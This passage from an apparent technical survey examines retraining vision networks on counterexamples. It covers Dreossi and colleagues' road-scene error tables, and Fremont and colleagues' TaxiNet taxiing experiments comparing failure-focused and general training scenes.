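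A second round of retraining could also weaken earlier corrections, even though the first-round counterexamples stayed in the training set. After the second round, the network with 8% added had a precision of 72.9% on first-round failures, down from 82.0% for the previous network. Either training on the new counterexamples partly undid the earlier corrections, or results vary considerably between training runs. Both possibilities make Halton's small lead harder to interpret.

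Retraining did almost no harm to performance on the original test scenes. Precision fell from 98.5% to 98.3% at most, and recall rose in every case. Over-representing failures can do more harm, as it did to an aircraft taxiing network. The effect on the original test scenes could also depend on the search method, but the paper doesn't report it for Halton or cross-entropy counterexamples.

Replacing even a small share of a training set with hard images can help. *Scenic* replaced 5% of 5,000 images with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Across eight runs, average precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while precision on ordinary scenes barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) also found that generated images helped most on hard cases, improving a standard detection score by 13% for easy kinds of object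 and 50% for hard ones.

The search for new failures took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the rising search time as an informal sign that the network was becoming more reliable. That is reasonable for random scenes from this generator, but they didn't check the final network with Halton or cross-entropy sampling, which might have found the remaining failures faster.

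The set of useful examples changes as the network learns, as it did in Vejendla's addition task. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) found that easy examples could later become hard. With pictures of school buses, the network struggled at first with colour and later with unusual shapes and viewpoints.

### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues record each counterexample in an error table to direct the search towards likely failures. Each row is a failed scene and each column is a feature, such as the car model, background, brightness or position. These features have plain meanings from the start, unlike the clusters of network activity in HUDD.

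For features without a natural order, the method counts which values occur together most often. In a table of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. For numerical features, the method uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures vary most. In another table, position across the road had the largest coefficient in this direction, at 0.77, followed by brightness at 0.44, contrast at 0.33 and sharpness at 0.28.

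The paper interprets these values in two contradictory ways. It first explains that a large value means the network fails regardless of that feature. In its first example, it concludes that the network is sensitive to the features with the largest values. In the second, it returns to the original explanation and concludes that image alterations matter more than position. Neither interpretation is reliable without a comparison to the successes. If the generator varies position more widely than brightness, position will vary more among the failures even if it has no effect on whether the network fails.

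The error table still helped the search. When Dreossi and colleagues sampled only from the areas it identified, 10,000 samples produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for random sampling and 96 with the minimum-distance rule. But Halton sampling found 287 without an error table.

They then retrained the network on 250 images chosen with the error table. On random failures, it reached a precision of 74.9% and a recall of 86.6%, almost as good as with 750 random counterexamples. They present this as a similar improvement from a third as many images. However, in their own loop, adding 17%, or 255 images, of random counterexamples improved precision and recall on random failures by about 12 points each, slightly more than adding 750 did. The saving in training images may therefore have little to do with the error table. They also don't report how the network retrained with the table's images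 performed on cross-entropy failures, the hardest test set.

In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) present a toolkit with three ways to use an error table for retraining: pick failures at random, pick the most similar ones, or generate new scenes from the principal component analysis. They recommend Halton and random sampling for varied data and cross-entropy sampling for finding similar counterexamples quickly, but they don't compare the three ways of using the table.

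A more reliable way to find the causes is to compare failures with successes. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, did this for squeezeDet in four simulated driving situations. They generated 950 scenes for each, recorded whether the detector succeeded, and learned rules that separated successes from failures. In one situation, the detector failed on 34.7% of scenes overall, but on 87.2% of 500 new scenes that followed the best failure rule, which required a particular car model less than nine metres away. In the other three situations, the best rules raised the failure rate from 27.7% to 44.9%, from 38.3% to 83.4% and from 10.4% to 57.3%.

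Such rules make counterexamples much easier to find, but they also narrow the range of scenes. Kim and colleagues suggest retraining on the new scenes but don't test this. A network trained only on nearby cars of one model could overfit to them, as *Scenic* suggests may have happened with its narrower replacement images.

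## Over-representing failures in an aircraft taxiing network

Once researchers know where a network fails, they can give those places a larger share of the training set. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. With a training set of fixed size, this raised the overall success rate slightly but made the aircraft track the centreline less well on the rest of the runway. They instead tried adding failure scenes to the training set of a finished network, which gave a worse result than adding the same number of ordinary scenes.

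### How TaxiNet steers and what counts as a failure

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how far its heading differs from the runway's direction. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

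Fremont and colleagues tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane. Each run lasted 30 seconds and had six parameters: the starting position along and across the runway, the heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, so they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres. After that it had to stay there. In effect, the requirement covers the last 20 seconds of the run, and the satisfaction function is

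1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30), in metres.

A run that strays to 1.6 metres scores −0.1 and one that strays to 31.5 metres scores −30, but each counts as one failure, so the share of runs in which the aircraft leaves the runway is a useful second measure.

### Early light, shadows and a crossing runway

In more than 4,000 random runs, the original system met the requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Boeing hadn't told the Berkeley members of the team which images it had used for training, so they had to infer gaps in the training data from the failures. They plotted the score against each parameter.

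The system worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings.

A third pattern, harder to explain, was poor performance under clear skies between 2 and 3 p.m., although the images were bright and the system did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the error tables for road scenes provided, because the test changed only the suspected cause.

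They also checked that the network was the right part to retrain. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, it met the requirement in all the failed cases they had found.

### Four training sets of the same size

For the first comparison, Fremont and colleagues trained new networks on new simulated images. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original, so any difference should come from the choice of scenes. One set used randomly chosen scenes, another used Halton sampling to spread the scenes evenly, and a third set over-represented the two stretches of runway where the retrained networks still did badly.

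| Training scenes | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| More from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Random scenes alone accounted for 27 of the 31 percentage points that the last network gained over the original, so comparing only those two networks would overstate the benefit of training on failures. The random scenes also removed the problems with time of day and cloud, without any extra emphasis on early mornings or shadows. The original training set evidently lacked variety, and broad new data corrected most of that.

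The one-point difference between random and evenly spread scenes could easily be chance. If each network had about 4,000 test runs, the last network's three-point lead over the evenly spread one is too large to come from the choice of test runs alone. But training the same kind of network twice could also give different results, and the paper reports only one figure for each kind. The team did repeat all the experiments with a copy of TaxiNet they had trained themselves, and the conclusions held.

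Keeping the size fixed means that every added scene from one stretch of runway replaces a scene from another. The new set divided the starting positions as follows:

| Metres along the runway | Share in the random set | Share in the new set | Number of scenes compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 | 20% | 35% | 1.75 times |
| 400–1,200 | 40% | 10% | a quarter |
| 1,200–1,600 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 times |
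| 1,600–2,000 | 20% | 5% | a quarter |

Over the rest of the runway, the resulting network did worse than both the network trained on random data and the one trained on evenly spread data. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might be necessary. This fits the table, where 60% of the starting positions now had only a quarter of their former scenes.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on where the aircraft will taxi. The paper gives no success rates for separate stretches, but suppose the new set raised success by 15 points on the favoured 40% of the runway and lowered it by five points on the other 60%. If starting positions were spread evenly, overall success would rise by 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. If only 10% of real starts were on the favoured stretches, it would fall by three points.

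After retraining, a typical run near the intersection also still broke the requirement. The violations were much milder, though, as the aircraft typically strayed several metres from the centreline but now rarely left the runway.

### Adding scenes to a finished network

The second comparison, in the paper's appendix, is closer to the usual repair loop, which keeps the old training data and adds new examples. Fremont and colleagues started with the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The runs differed only in the kind of scene added.

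The general scenes came from the same random generator as before. The intersection scenes all lay between 1,350 and 1,550 metres along the runway. The third kind came from cross-entropy sampling, used to learn where the network failed. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler drew about 79% of positions from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% from between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% from the first 200 metres.

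| Added scenes | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 82% |
| General | 85% |
| Learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Intersection only | 73% |

With the same amount of additional data and training, general scenes raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. The learned failures left it at 82%, three points lower than with general scenes, though a before-and-after comparison would show no difference. The intersection scenes left it 12 points lower than with general scenes, compared with nine points lower than before retraining.

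The control also rules out overfitting from the 20 extra epochs alone as the cause of the drop, because the network with general scenes trained for just as long and improved. But the control can't separate the benefit of more scenes from the benefit of longer training. That would take a fourth network, trained for 20 more epochs on only the old data.

In the road-scene experiments, by contrast, adding counterexamples did almost no harm on ordinary scenes. The 85% from general scenes is close to the 86% from the best network in the first comparison. Fremont and colleagues conclude that none of these ways of extending an existing set worked better than generating a larger set from scratch.

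### Why the intersection scenes did harm

The most obvious possible cause is the shift in the training data, and it is the only one the paper tests. The three extended sets were the same size and the three networks were trained the same way, so apart from chance variation between training runs, the differences must come from the kind of scene added.

But the share of intersection scenes can't be the whole explanation. Random sampling puts 10% of scenes between 1,350 and 1,550 metres, and the added scenes raised that share to 25%. In the first comparison, the set that favoured the intersection also had 25% of its scenes in this stretch, yet it produced the best network, at 86%. That set had far fewer scenes from the rest of the runway, whereas the extended set kept them all.

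Several other things differed between those two networks. The better one was trained on more scenes of the approach to the intersection and of the runway start. It also seems to have been trained on its mix of scenes from the beginning, while the 73% network was a finished network retrained on new scenes. The better network's validation set was general, but the 73% network's validation set, like its training set, had extra intersection scenes. If the team used validation error to choose which version of a network to keep, those extra scenes would have favoured versions that did well at the intersection at the expense of performance elsewhere.

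The intersection images may be poor training material. With the centreline and edge markings hidden, an image may contain too little information to tell where the aircraft is. The network's estimate would then be a guess or depend on accidental details of the scene, and training on such images could worsen its estimates elsewhere. The gaze images of closed eyes would be a similar case, since no amount of retraining could correct the errors on them. However, the learned failure distribution also came mostly from around the intersection, and the network retrained on it did no worse than the starting network, which counts against this explanation.

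A small network could have trouble fitting both the intersection and the ordinary runway. The reported sizes of these taxiing networks vary widely. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a 2025 analysis of TaxiNet, describes a network of 24 layers, five of them convolutional. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing system with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It's unclear which is closer to the network that was retrained here. Since all the networks in the appendix presumably had the same design, size alone can't explain why their results differed, but a larger network might have learned the intersection without losing accuracy elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues leave a more complex network, a larger training set and more rounds of the loop to future work.

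Training for too few epochs could have had a similar effect, if it stopped while the network was still adjusting to the new scenes. Measuring success on each stretch of runway during a longer training run would test this. If success recovered on the rest of the runway, the harm was temporary.

### Later retraining of TaxiNet

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, retrained a version of TaxiNet with a public training set. Their requirement was only that the aircraft stay on the runway. Instead of simulating every run, they calculated the steering command at about a million combinations of position, heading and viewing conditions. From these they trained a second network to estimate

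V(x) = the smallest distance to the runway's edge over the next ten seconds, starting from x,

where the distance is negative once the aircraft has left the runway. Starting points with V(x) ≤ 0 are unsafe. The calculation took about 15 hours, while simulating a million runs would have taken around 70 days.

Some failures occurred because the network mistook markings at the side of the runway for the centreline. From some positions it therefore did better at night, when the markings weren't visible. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a large error in the network's estimate often did no harm, because the aircraft recovered, while a small one could lead it off the runway. Choosing training images by the size of the error would have missed some dangerous cases and included many harmless ones.

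The researchers took images from the unsafe starting points at one airport, in clear weather in the morning and at night, and added them to the original data. They had to repeat these images to give them enough influence. One round of retraining shrank the unsafe region by 20%. On a runway at another airport, the network's average error fell by 10% over 125 random runs.

But on that second runway, some starting points became less safe, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting what it had learned. The retrained system also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature absent from the added images. This resembles the harm that Fremont and colleagues found outside the intersection. The experiment had no control with general images, so we can't tell how much of the 20% came from choosing failures and how much from more data and training.

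Some failures call for a fix other than retraining. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) monitor both the images and the network's outputs during simulated taxiing. If both change, as at a new airport, they recommend collecting new data and retraining with weights. If only the images change, the camera may be wearing out, and they recommend replacing it.

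No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison between failure scenes and general scenes on a taxiing network. Taxiing is still used as a test case, but mostly for verification, as in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing controller joined to an image generator. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variations in the image, instead of thousands of pixels. A verifier could in principle supply counterexamples for retraining such a network, but they would be only as realistic as the generator's images.

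### Similar comparisons in robots and driving

Newer work on other vision-based controllers does include control experiments. *FailPoint-X* (2026) retrained robot policies on recordings of people taking over from a failing robot. This improved recovery from failures more than continued training on ordinary demonstrations did. But one policy trained on takeovers succeeded from only 14.0% of normal starts, compared with 43.9% for the original policy. A policy trained on a mixture of data succeeded from 27.5%, but its recovery improved less.

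The people had moved the robots more slowly than the original policy did, and the retrained policies copied the slow movements and often ran out of time, so the robots hadn't just forgotten their skills. *AeroRSI* (2026) describes a similar problem in drones that navigate by camera. Corrections often involve turning, so a drone trained only on corrections turns too much even when nothing is wrong. The remedy is to add scenes from successful flights that need no correction, with the current policy's own actions as the right answers. For TaxiNet, the simulator could supply the true position for such scenes, so any errors in the old network wouldn't carry over.

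Concentrating on failures can still help. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared ways of dividing new training data among driving situations, with the same number of training steps for each. Giving more data to situations where the model had failed worked better than equal shares or random sampling, and updating the shares after each round worked better still. Spreading the training over several rounds made little difference by itself, since with equal shares the model scored 0.691 with several rounds and 0.695 with one. This method keeps data from the original task in training, as the second TaxiNet comparison did, but it also has a rule for deciding whether to accept a retrained model.

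Another option is to use the results of test runs to set the training mix. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, retrained a network that finds landing pads for drones. They adjusted how strongly to vary the size and brightness of the training images, rather than adding failures. After each retraining, they counted successful landings in a simulator and fitted a statistical model to predict the success of untried settings. They chose which settings to try next by balancing predicted success against uncertainty, as in the driving search by Viswanadha and colleagues. They report better landing performance in simulation. The same procedure could choose the share of intersection scenes for TaxiNet, as long as the test runs covered the whole runway and so counted any losses away from the intersections.
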